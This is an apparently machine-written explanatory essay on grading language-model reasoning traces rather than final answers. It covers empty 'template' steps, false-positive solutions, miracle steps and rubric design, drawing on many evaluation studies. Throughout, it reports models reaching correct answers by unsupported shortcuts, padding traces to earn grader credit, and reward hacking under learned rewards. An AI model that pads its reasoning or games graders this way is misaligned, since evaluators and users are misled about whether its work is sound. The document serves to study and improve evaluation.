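# Grading a language model's reasoning instead of its final answer, and detecting empty steps

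## What is an empty reasoning step, and how does grading the process differ from grading the answer?

Language models usually write out intermediate steps before answering, and a grader can mark those steps as well as the answer. Outcome scoring marks only the final answer, usually against a reference, while process scoring marks the steps, whether or not the final answer is right. Researchers developed process scoring mainly to catch mistakes, such as a wrong sum or an inference that does not follow. But a step can also fail without containing a mistake if it is empty, meaning that it adds no claim, inference or evidence about the problem. Template-filling means producing every part that a format calls for, but with empty steps in some or all of them.

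Take a small problem. A shop takes 20% off a €100 coat and then charges 20% tax on the reduced price. Does the customer pay more than €100, less than €100, or exactly €100? A sound response, a miscalculated response and a template response might run as follows:

- "The discount leaves €80. Tax on €80 is €16. The customer pays €96, which is less."
- "The discount leaves €80. Tax on €80 is €18. The customer pays €98, which is less."
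- "I will consider the assumptions. There are several factors to weigh. Having weighed them, I conclude that the customer pays less."

Outcome scoring gives all of them full marks. A grader who reads the steps can mark the claim that tax on €80 is €18 as false. The miscalculated response is a false-positive solution, which means its answer is correct but its reasoning is unsound. The same grader would find no false sentences in the template response.

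### Traces, rubrics and rewards

The written steps form a reasoning trace. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) separates the trace from the query and the final answer. Graders divide the trace into steps by convention. Many split the text at sentences or blank lines, and some have a language model split it. The choice affects any count of empty steps, because an empty sentence may be part of a paragraph that has content.

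When a response can be good or bad in several respects, graders often use a rubric, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. Some rubrics cover only the final response, while process-level rubrics cover the intermediate steps. A judge, who may be a person but is more often another language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combined the decisions into one number with a weighted average:

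score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds criterion j met and 0 if not, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Outcome scoring is the special case where the only criterion is that the final answer matches the reference.

The wording of the criteria can change the scores a good deal. Suppose the rubric for the coat problem has two essential criteria, "concludes that the customer pays less" and "finds a tax of €16", and one important criterion, "discusses the assumptions". Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential items at 1.0 and important items at 0.7. With those weights and a lenient judge, the template response earns 1.7 out of 2.7, or 0.63, and the miscalculated response earns 0.37. The sound response earns 0.74 because it applies the right assumption without discussing it. "Discusses the assumptions" is a presence criterion, meaning that a response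 can satisfy it just by including the element. Suppose it is replaced with "applies the tax to the reduced price", a substance criterion, which requires particular content. The sound response then rises to 1 and the miscalculated response to 0.63, while the template response falls to 0.37, all of which comes from its correct conclusion.

In reinforcement learning the score becomes a reward. The model answers the same question several times, a program or judge scores each response, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its first reasoning models, sets out one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization. It compares each response with the others in its group:

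advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

DeepSeek used groups of 16, but a group of four is enough to show the effect. Suppose the group contains the three coat responses and one that concludes the customer pays exactly €100. Outcome scoring gives them rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the template response gets the same advantage as the sound one and the other correct response, +0.58, while the incorrect response gets −1.73.

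DeepSeek's reward for its experimental model R1-Zero had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and the other for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags. The tag reward checked only that a trace was present, so two template sentences between the tags would earn it. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately put no constraint on the trace's content because they suspected that human ideas about good reasoning might limit what the model could discover. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Where a program can check the answer, a reward that ignores the content of the reasoning can still make a model much better at solving problems, but it gives no assurance about the quality of any particular trace.

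Researchers have switched between grading steps and grading answers more than once. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison, on grade-school problems, and found similar rates of wrong final answers under both approaches. In 2023 a team at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a reward model trained on those labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers. Researchers then returned to grading answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which an answer-checking function replaces the learned reward model, and DeepSeek applied the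 idea at large scale in January 2025. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps and given it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the recorded reasons: a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned process reward leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. However, many questions in medicine or science have no answer that a program can check, and in July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues proposed using rubric scores as the reward for them. A language model with access to a reference answer wrote the rubrics, which had 7 to 20 items per question. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (November 2026) continues this work in domains where no such check exists.

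### What step graders look for

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the many published criteria for a reasoning step into four groups. Groundedness means the step is true to the information in the query, so a step that prices the coat at €120 fails. Validity means the step contains no errors. It must follow from what came before, or at least not contradict it, and its arithmetic must be right. Coherence means earlier steps supply what the step needs. "Adding the €16 gives €96" is incoherent if no earlier step explains where the €16 came from. Utility means the step contributes to reaching the correct answer.

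An empty step such as "There are several factors to weigh" is grounded, coherent and valid because it asserts nothing that could violate these criteria. It is grounded because it contradicts nothing in the query, and coherent because it relies on no earlier result. It is valid, at least on the looser definition, because it contains no calculation to get wrong and conflicts with no earlier step. A strict grader, who requires every step to follow from previous ones, might object, but would have to treat an obvious remark as a conclusion.

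The result on the remaining criterion, utility, depends on how it is measured. The template sentence fails if utility means progress along a correct solution. Many automatic graders instead estimate a value, the probability that the model will reach the right answer from this point. A capable model will solve the coat problem after almost any opening, so the value stays near 1 and the template sentence scores as well as the calculation. One remedy is to measure how much the step changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Conditional V-information, one of the metrics in the survey, is the log-probability of the correct answer with the step minus the log-probability without it. An empty step should score about zero, but so will a sound step on a problem that is easy for the model.

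*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging steps on relevance and coherence as well as correctness. A relevant step is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution, so an empty step would not qualify. A coherent step follows logically from the steps before it. To see whether the two qualities matter, the researchers hired mathematics teachers to label every step in 100 model-written solutions from each of two benchmarks. Half of the solutions contained an error. Among the flawed solutions to grade-school problems, those whose steps were all relevant and coherent still reached the correct answer 52% of the time, against 24% for the rest. This comparison covers only about 50 solutions, all of them flawed, and does not count empty steps separately.

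The same team had language models act as judges, showing them only the question and the steps so far so that the ending could not influence their judgments. On the grade-school set, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the teachers' relevance labels 91.5% of the time. However, most steps are relevant, so a judge can score well by approving nearly everything. GPT-4o scored 0.737 out of 1 on macro-F1, which gives the rare irrelevant steps as much weight as the common relevant ones.

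Human labelling schemes have often let empty steps through by design. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake" in each solution, which excluded empty steps because a major mistake had to express incorrect information or put the correct solution out of reach unless the model undid it. Lightman and colleagues came closer to identifying empty steps by letting labellers mark each step positive, negative or neutral. The instructions reserved "neutral" for steps that were reasonable, correct and easy to verify but did not progress towards the solution. In the first phase, labellers extended solutions one step at a time and often got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps". The team responded by generating whole solutions in advance and having labellers stop at the first negative step.

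Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step probabilities together, counting neutral steps as positive. With this rule, the reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 77.4% when neutral steps counted as negative. This small difference does not show that neutral steps are harmless, because the test checked only whether the selected solution ended in the right answer, and padding a correct solution does not change its answer. Multiplication does slightly penalize length (ten steps at 0.99 each come to about 0.90), but the penalty applies to useful and useless steps alike.

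In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) inserted true but needless steps into solutions to grade-school problems and measured how often existing step graders kept them. The steps were duplicates, paraphrases, circular reasoning, or true statements irrelevant to the goal. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large grader trained to judge correctness, kept 84% of the duplicates and 90% of the irrelevant steps. ReasonEval-34B, which also scores redundancy, kept 78% of the duplicates but only 3% of the irrelevant steps, so not every grader misses irrelevant steps. These results make it likely that correctness graders will also pass empty steps, but Lee and Yu did not test that, because all the steps they inserted had content.

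### Four tests for emptiness

A general impression of vagueness is a poor guide to whether a step is empty, because people agree on some clear cases but dispute many others. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a close relative of the empty step called empty rhetoric, which is fluent, superficially persuasive text that lacks substantive content. When they asked people to label empty rhetoric and three other kinds of misleading text, agreement was barely better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A model acting as judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed.

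Narrower questions may do better. Four of them, asked of a single step, capture most of what "empty" ought to mean:

1. Transfer: could the sentence go unchanged into an answer to a different problem?
2. Deletion: would removing it take any claim out of the argument?
3. Falsity: could it be false?
4. Use: does a later step rely on it?

A step is empty if it could appear unchanged in solutions to other problems, deleting it removes no claim, nothing could make it false, and no later step uses it. Any one of these tests, applied alone, would mislabel some steps as empty. "The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees" fits thousands of problems, but it is a real claim and a proof may depend on it. "Let x be the original price" can't be false because it is a definition, but later steps need it. Deleting an exact repetition of an earlier calculation removes no claim, but the repetition is specific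 to the problem. A calculation that leads nowhere isn't used later, but it still asserts something. The falsity test also shouldn't be applied too literally. "There are several factors to weigh" could be called false of a problem with one factor, but the sentence is so loose that no fact about the problem would settle whether it is true.

The use test requires the whole trace. A judge who sees only the preceding steps, as in the method of Do and colleagues, avoids hindsight bias but cannot know whether a definition or lemma will matter later.

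Applying the tests to single steps from answers to the coat problem separates emptiness from several faults that resemble it.

| Step | Transfers? | Deletion removes a claim? | Could be false? | Used later? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are several factors to weigh." | Yes | No | No | No | Empty |
| "Tax on €80 is €18." | No | Yes | Yes, and it is | Yes | Wrong |
| "As already found, the discount leaves €80." | No | No | Yes | No | Redundant |
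| "100 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 96, so less." | No | Yes | Yes | It is the conclusion | Terse |
| "The receipt shows a total of €96." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fabricated |
| "Tax on €80 is €16", written after the model had settled on its answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unfaithful |

Redundancy is the fault researchers most often confuse with emptiness. The labelling prompt in *ChainPrune* (2026), a study of overlong traces, has a single category for steps that repeat earlier reasoning, add no useful content or elaborate needlessly, so its labels don't distinguish padding from repetition. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) has separate labels for steps that repeat a plan the model has already laid out and steps that restate information from the task description. Both kinds of step have content, but it is content the reader already has.

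Others define redundancy by what the model needs to answer correctly. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cuts the trace short and asks the same model for its answer. Everything after the point where the model can already answer correctly is redundant. The paper treats whether the model generated a step in vain as a separate question, and the coat problem shows why this distinction is needed. A strong model may be able to answer after the first sentence, which would make the tax calculation redundant for the model, but that calculation is still the part of the argument a reader would want to check.

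A fabricated step, unlike an empty one, has content, but that content is ungrounded. The sentence about the receipt is specific, could be false and supports the conclusion, so it passes every test for content, even though the problem mentions no receipt. Any rule that rewards specific detail will therefore also reward invented detail, unless another part of the rubric checks the source.

Unfaithfulness is a separate problem, and it cannot be detected just by reading the trace. Lee and Hockenmaier note that the literature uses "faithful" in two ways, for text that is consistent with the query and earlier steps, and for text that accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Here it has the second meaning. A trace can be correct, specific and complete and still have played no part in producing the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls steps "decorative" when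 removing them leaves the model's answer unchanged. The deletion test above instead checks whether removing a step loses a claim from the text, which requires no experiment on the model.

In a simulated shopping task, Liang and colleagues found that empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on how well users chose, whereas true but misleading statements made their choices clearly worse. The study tested sales advice from 2024-era models, not reasoning traces. If the finding carries over to traces, empty steps are a problem mainly because graders give them credit, and less because they mislead readers. There is also reason to expect empty steps in traces, because in the same study, instructing models to reason step by step before replying consistently increased empty rhetoric in the replies, by 20.9% for GPT-4o-mini.

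### Hard cases

Planning sentences are the most common source of dispute. "I will break this problem into steps" is empty on all four tests. "I will take off the discount first and then apply the tax to what is left" is not empty, because it commits the model to an order of operations and a reading of the problem, either of which could be wrong, and the rest of the solution follows it. *ATTNPO* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, instructs its labelling model to count reasoning plans as necessary. That rule is reasonable for specific plans but too generous for generic ones. It also helps to check whether the model carries out the plan. If it writes "I will consider the assumptions" and no assumption ever appears, the sentence has contributed nothing to the reasoning.

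A small change in meaning is weak evidence that a step is empty, so deleting steps on that basis risks removing too much. Lee and Yu measured how far each step moved the argument forward by the change in a numerical representation of the text. When they deleted every step that made only a small change, the model's accuracy when answering from the shortened trace fell by 5.38 percentage points. When they merged those steps into their neighbours instead, most of the loss disappeared. Some sentences that seem to make little progress are evidently needed to connect the others.

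Routine safety checks are harder to grade, because the right thing to say may be generic. "Check for allergies before prescribing" belongs unchanged in answers to many medical questions, and leaving it out could be dangerous. It has content as advice to a clinician, since deleting it removes a recommendation, but it adds very little to reasoning about one patient because it does not report the result of any check. "The notes record a penicillin allergy, so amoxicillin is ruled out" does report one. A grader can reasonably credit the generic sentence under a criterion for safe advice but not under a criterion for reasoning about the case. *ATTNPO* uses a stricter prompt, which labels any additional verification of already correct reasoning as redundant. This suits a project that aims to shorten traces, but it would be a bad rule for drug doses, where a second calculation is worth having even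 when it confirms the first.

An abandoned attempt usually has content. One of the solutions printed by Lightman and colleagues needs a number whose square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. The model tries 3, gets 9, and moves on to 5, whose square is 25 and works. No later line uses the result for 3, so a strict reading of the use test counts against that step. But the step should pass because it is specific to the problem, could have been false, and eliminates a candidate. A model that writes "Wait, let me look at this from another angle" and then repeats what it had has only introduced a new attempt, though such introductions can fool judges. Another solution in the same collection, to a problem about a class average, includes the line "I can do the arithmetic in my head or use a calculator", which rules nothing out and would fit any problem with numbers in it.

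A step can be short and still complete. "0.8 × 1.2 is less than 1" is enough to solve the coat problem for anyone comfortable with percentages. A student may need the intermediate prices as explanation, but the step is not empty. "The result follows by a standard argument" is longer but contains less, unless the writer names the argument. Readers differ in how much they can fill in unaided, and experts disagree about it too. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, one group of researchers annotated the statement that a part of something is present in that thing as a necessary step in a science explanation, while another group annotated it as unnecessary. A rubric for reasoning therefore has to specify the reader before it can define how much detail is enough. Whether a step has any content is a separate question that can't be judged by the step's length.

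## What does a correct final answer hide?

Outcome scoring gives the template response to the coat problem full marks because its conclusion is right. A right conclusion is some evidence of sound reasoning, but only weak evidence if the model could easily have reached it another way. The coat problem has three possible answers, so a random guess is right a third of the time. Random guesses rarely work on harder problems, but models have other ways to reach an answer without an argument for it.

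### Right answers without an argument

A model may remember the answer instead of deriving it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics problem that tests whether the solver can derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope from the law of elasticity. One model got stuck on the derivation, wrote "let's recall known fact", and gave the correct shape, a parabola, with a two-line justification.

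Guessing works better when the problem supplies a way to check the guess. Another model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It proposed thallium sulphate from memory and confirmed that the percentage matched. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

A model can also make an error that happens not to change its answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's solution to a problem in which a point goes through the same process six times. Each round reflects the point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model undid the operations in the right order but counted each operation as a whole round, so it undid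 two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), is still correct, because any even number of rounds returns a point to where it started.

Models also generalise from too few cases. On a problem about the 2023rd row of a triangle of numbers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet worked through early cases, found that a key quantity had the same value at 21 as at 1, and concluded that it repeats. The pattern led to the right answer, but neither model proved that it continues.

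Sometimes no visible reasoning leads to the correct answer. For example, a model derives x = −827 from a wrong equation, then gives the correct value, x = 73, on the next line. Yuan and colleagues call such a jump a miracle step.

### Counting the failures

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics with a reward for the final answer alone, then looked for these patterns in its responses. The model answered each of 170 problems from four benchmarks four times, which gave 680 responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways unsound solutions reach right answers. Four annotators then read the responses, extended the list where needed, and sorted the false-positive solutions into six types.

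| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero, but the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | After some confused steps, writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the largest area | 18 |
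| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The counts add up to 131, but one response can show several types. The types also differ in severity. A miracle step leaves the answer with no support, while one extra line would repair the unchecked division. In a separate comparison of human and automatic judging, people classed 152 (38%) of this model's 403 correct-answer solutions as unsound.

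To find out where miracle steps come from, the team made the model answer without writing any steps and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other types of false positive. Apparently, the model had some access to the correct answers to many problems before it wrote any derivation, and could jump to the answer when the derivation failed.

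Yuan and colleagues think memorisation from pretraining is a likely contributor. They argue that the problems were not simply easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems at the first attempt, even with written steps. Luck alone would not explain the correct answers either, because answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, run from 0 to 999, and 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

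Estimation is harder to rule out. For a problem whose answer is 809, the model's candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like estimating the answer than remembering it. The researchers accept that the link to memorisation is only a correlation. The annotators had found only 21 miracle steps, so the gap between 83% and 63% may also be due to a few problems.

Larger models produce false positives too. The team picked 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound solution. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, but 4 of those 29 solutions were unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsound solutions for 8 of its 27 correct answers, Claude 4 Sonnet for 11 of 26, and OpenAI's o4-mini for 12 of 25.

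The rates of unsound reasoning are probably lower on ordinary problems, because the selection favoured problems whose answers are easier to reach than to justify. Each model answered each problem only once. With 4 unsound solutions in 29, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 5% to 31%. The annotators also had trouble assessing some of o4-mini's solutions because they were so terse, which may have inflated its rate.

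### Rewarding the solution instead of the answer

The team's remedy was to replace the answer-only reward with a mark for the whole solution, from what they call the Rubric Reward Model. Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Its instructions were to target the failures in the table, for instance by requiring explicit checks of preconditions, and to accept any valid method. Gemini then marked a large set of solutions against the rubrics, and the team trained another 4-billion-parameter model to predict those marks. It learned first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

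reward = 1 − |predicted mark − Gemini's mark| / 10

A prediction of 7 where Gemini gave 9 therefore earned 0.8. The finished reward model then scored the solutions of a fresh copy of the small solver while that copy was being trained, and these scores replaced the answer check.

The researchers measured the effect with Pass@1024, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts has the right answer. The verified version also requires Gemini to judge the reasoning sound. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% for the model trained on answers and 62.6% for the model trained on rubrics. Without verification, the scores were about 58% and 84%, so rewarding the reasoning also led to right answers on more problems.

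Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer solutions having more chances for mistakes. On the problem of the reflected point, for example, the rubric-trained model proved that two rounds return the point to its starting position, then got a coordinate wrong in an unnecessary final check. That solution counts as a false positive even though its proof is valid.

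The count behind the 71% excludes every solution to which Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so it misses flaws the rubric cannot detect. Human labels on a smaller sample show a more modest change. The unsound share of correct-answer solutions fell from 38% to about 33%, while the number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304. Also, 17.6% of the solutions that the reward model scored 10 out of 10 were false positives.

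Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training marks and verified the results. The human check found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model. But the team did not test Gemini's marking without a rubric, so part of the gain may come from training on a strong model's marks rather than from the rubrics.

### Older and newer models

In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions to competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards for right answers. The models answered 117 of 146 problems correctly, but the students found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those correct answers. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were correct and none had a sound argument. A single step that did not follow was enough to fail a solution, but many of the faults were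 serious. The students attributed 59.8% of the flawed solutions to logical fallacies and 34.1% to guessing.

Newer models do better on some tasks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found an error in 24 of 154 reasoning traces in which three frontier models reached the correct answer to hard physics questions. The two studies used different subjects and definitions of an error, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

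Ren and colleagues compared successive models on the same problems. They looked for "solution hacking", in which a solution replaces the step a problem is meant to test with recall, guessing or search. The share of these solutions fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

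Shortcuts were much more common on hard problems. Across all the models, the team's automatic detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Among correct answers to the harder problems, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison. For three of the stronger models, shortcuts made up a larger share of correct answers in mathematics (about 21%) than in physics (5%).

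Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because their detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts with PhDs had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. But if those error rates held in other samples, the detector would overstate any true rate below about 30%, because wrongly flagged clean solutions would outnumber missed shortcuts.

A shortcut can also be a valid argument. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The researchers count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. The same study found that an ordinary step checker detects shortcuts poorly,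 because a competent search may contain no false steps.

### Wrong reasoning and empty reasoning

Almost all of this evidence is about reasoning that is wrong, incomplete or of the wrong kind. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues had a category for empty steps. Ren and colleagues asked whether the model used an acceptable method. An annotator who read "Having weighed the relevant factors, we find x = 1003" would probably have labelled it a miracle step or a guess. Some of the counts may therefore include empty reasoning, but we can't tell how much.

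Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford come closest to measuring emptiness in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer, and measured whether each trace contained enough information to determine an answer. To do this, they deleted the answer from the trace, then had GPT-4o-mini answer once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question together. The trace counts as sufficient if the two answers agree. In the coat problem, a model could work out an answer from a trace that says "the discount leaves €80 and the tax is €16", but not from one that says "there are several factors to weigh".

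For a 3-billion-parameter model, sufficiency fell during training on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to general plans and partial restatements of the instructions, which is close to template-filling. However, on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the traces reliably became more informative. A step can also score low on sufficiency without being empty. For example, "0.8 × 1.2 is less than 1" solves the coat problem, but a reader who has not seen the question could not tell what it answers.

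### Is a right answer all a user needs?

The objection to process scoring is a good one for a single question with a known answer. Someone who asks for the shape of an elastic rope can use the answer "a parabola" whether the model derived it or remembered it. People rely on memory too, and Ren and colleagues exclude subjects in which the questions test recall.

The case for outcome scoring is weaker when a test score is supposed to predict performance on other problems. The model that mixed up operations and rounds got the right answer for six rounds. If the point goes through four rounds instead, the same method gives (−7, 3), while the correct starting point is still (−7, −1). Outcome scoring on the original problem would have credited the model with a correct method it did not have.

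Users also ask questions for which nobody has an answer key. A benchmark can identify which guesses are wrong, but the user sees only a confident answer. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues told three strong models to mark which steps they had derived and which they had guessed, and allowed them to decline problems they could not solve rigorously. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of problems with answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts that the models could not replace with a derivation. Many users would rather know which answers rely on such shortcuts.

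Some users act on the explanation as well as the answer. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a medical model, reports that the answers to complex multiple-choice medical questions can often be guessed. The developers used only multiple-choice questions in the reinforcement-learning stage, and concluded that the model could learn to answer correctly without mastering the clinical logic. Even when such a model's diagnosis is correct, a doctor who also accepts its reasons for ruling out another disease might cancel a test that the patient needs.

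Rewarding correct answers during training can also reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to produce them. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 20% to 40% of the correct solutions from three open models contained unreliable reasoning, as judged by a model. When they rewarded one 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers alone, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. Penalizing those flawed solutions as much as wrong answers slowed early progress but led to higher final scores on AIME 2024.

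This suggested that solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning help a weak model and hold back a stronger one, so Ding and colleagues gave them an intermediate reward. A solution earns 1 if its answer is correct and its reasoning is sound, 0 if its answer is correct but its reasoning is flawed, and −1 if its answer is wrong. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If a group of eight has one flawed solution, two sound ones and five wrong ones, the average is −0.375, so training encourages the flawed solution. Once the model improves and the group has five sound solutions and two wrong ones, the average is +0.375, so training discourages the flawed solution.

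*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers still favours sound reasoning. Suppose sound traces lead to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. Sound traces then receive the reward three times as often, so training makes them more common without anyone reading them.

The argument depends on whether the model can answer without its trace. If it can, an empty trace earns the reward as often as a full derivation, so training gives the model no incentive to write the derivation. The Stanford results fit this account. On the tasks where traces became uninformative and had little influence on the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better.

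Measuring whether the reasoning has improved is also difficult. One measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt only if a judge accepts its reasoning as well as its answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that inserting errors into solutions barely changed the judges' acceptance rates as long as the final answer stayed correct.

### When checking the answer is enough

Outcome scoring is much cheaper than judging the reasoning. Comparing an answer with a reference costs almost nothing, while Guo and colleagues estimated that having Gemini 2.5 Pro judge their 204 solutions cost $9.32, or about 5 cents each. At that rate, judging the 72,000 solutions from one training pass through the 9,000 problems that Yuan and colleagues used, with eight attempts at each, would cost about $3,300. Process judges also reject good work. In the human comparison by Yuan and colleagues, Gemini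 flagged 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound.

Checking only the answer still requires a reliable key and a program that recognises equivalent answers. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined 152 apparent failures on three public benchmarks and attributed 148 to the benchmark or the grader. Reading the reasoning can reveal such cases, because a sound derivation of an answer marked wrong is a reason to doubt the key.

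Scoring only the final answer is enough when the answer is hard to guess, the check is complete and nobody will rely on the explanation. The six primes meet the first two conditions, since anyone can test them for primality and multiply them. Software tests are less conclusive because they cover only some inputs, and a program can pass them with hard-coded outputs.

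## How is a rubric for reasoning written?

A rubric for reasoning states what the reasoning should contain in a form a judge can check. Designing one means choosing between general and problem-specific criteria, finding someone to write them, dividing and weighting them, and deciding which should subtract points and whether the judge rules on each one separately. Most of these choices affect how much credit an empty step can earn.

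### General or problem-specific criteria

A team can write a general criterion, such as "the reasoning is clear and well supported", once and apply it to thousands of problems. However, a model can often satisfy such a criterion with generic sentences that would fit any problem. Problem-specific criteria are harder to satisfy this way, but they can also exclude good answers that the writer did not foresee.

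Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked the experts writing criteria for *MoReBench*, a test of moral reasoning, to avoid both faults. Each criterion had to be "highly specific to the moral case", yet general enough that most good responses would meet it. In one case, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must choose between turning back and pressing on to collect unique medical data. Alex, the most reliable climber, shows mild confusion, an early sign of altitude sickness. Maya, the team's physiologist, believes she can monitor Alex safely, but a rescue would be nearly impossible.

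The table shows three presence criteria rewritten as substance criteria. The first presence criterion is a shortened version of one in the published rubric for the climbing case, and the last row uses the coat problem again.

| Presence criterion | Substance criterion | What the rewrite rules out | A sound answer it might exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recognises that multiple moral issues are involved" | "Explains that Alex may become too ill to descend where no rescue is possible" | A list of words such as safety, fairness and duty | Turning back because a confused climber cannot properly consent to the risk |
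| "Discusses a counterargument" | "Answers Maya's claim that she can monitor Alex safely" | "Some may disagree, but on balance this is right" | Answering the objection that the research could save lives |
| "Checks the result" | "Reaches €96 by a second calculation" | "I have double-checked and the answer holds" | Noting that a 20% tax on a lower price adds less than the discount took off |

Each rewrite accepts only one good argument, even though there are others. A writer can broaden a criterion without making it vague by describing what the content must achieve and giving examples. The second rewrite could become "answers an objection that would reverse the recommendation if it were sound, such as Maya's offer to monitor Alex or the lives the research might save". The judge must then decide whether an unlisted objection qualifies, so judges may disagree more often.

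### Who writes the criteria

Having experts write rubrics is slow and expensive, so many teams use a language model instead, as with the Rubric Reward Model, whose rubrics were written by Gemini. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether a model or a person writes the rubric. They selected 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one response but the choice was hard to judge, for instance because the worse response was longer or sounded more confident. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses.

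Seven models then tried to pick the preferred response. They were right 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time with the human rubrics. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Switching to the human rubrics raised each model's accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points.

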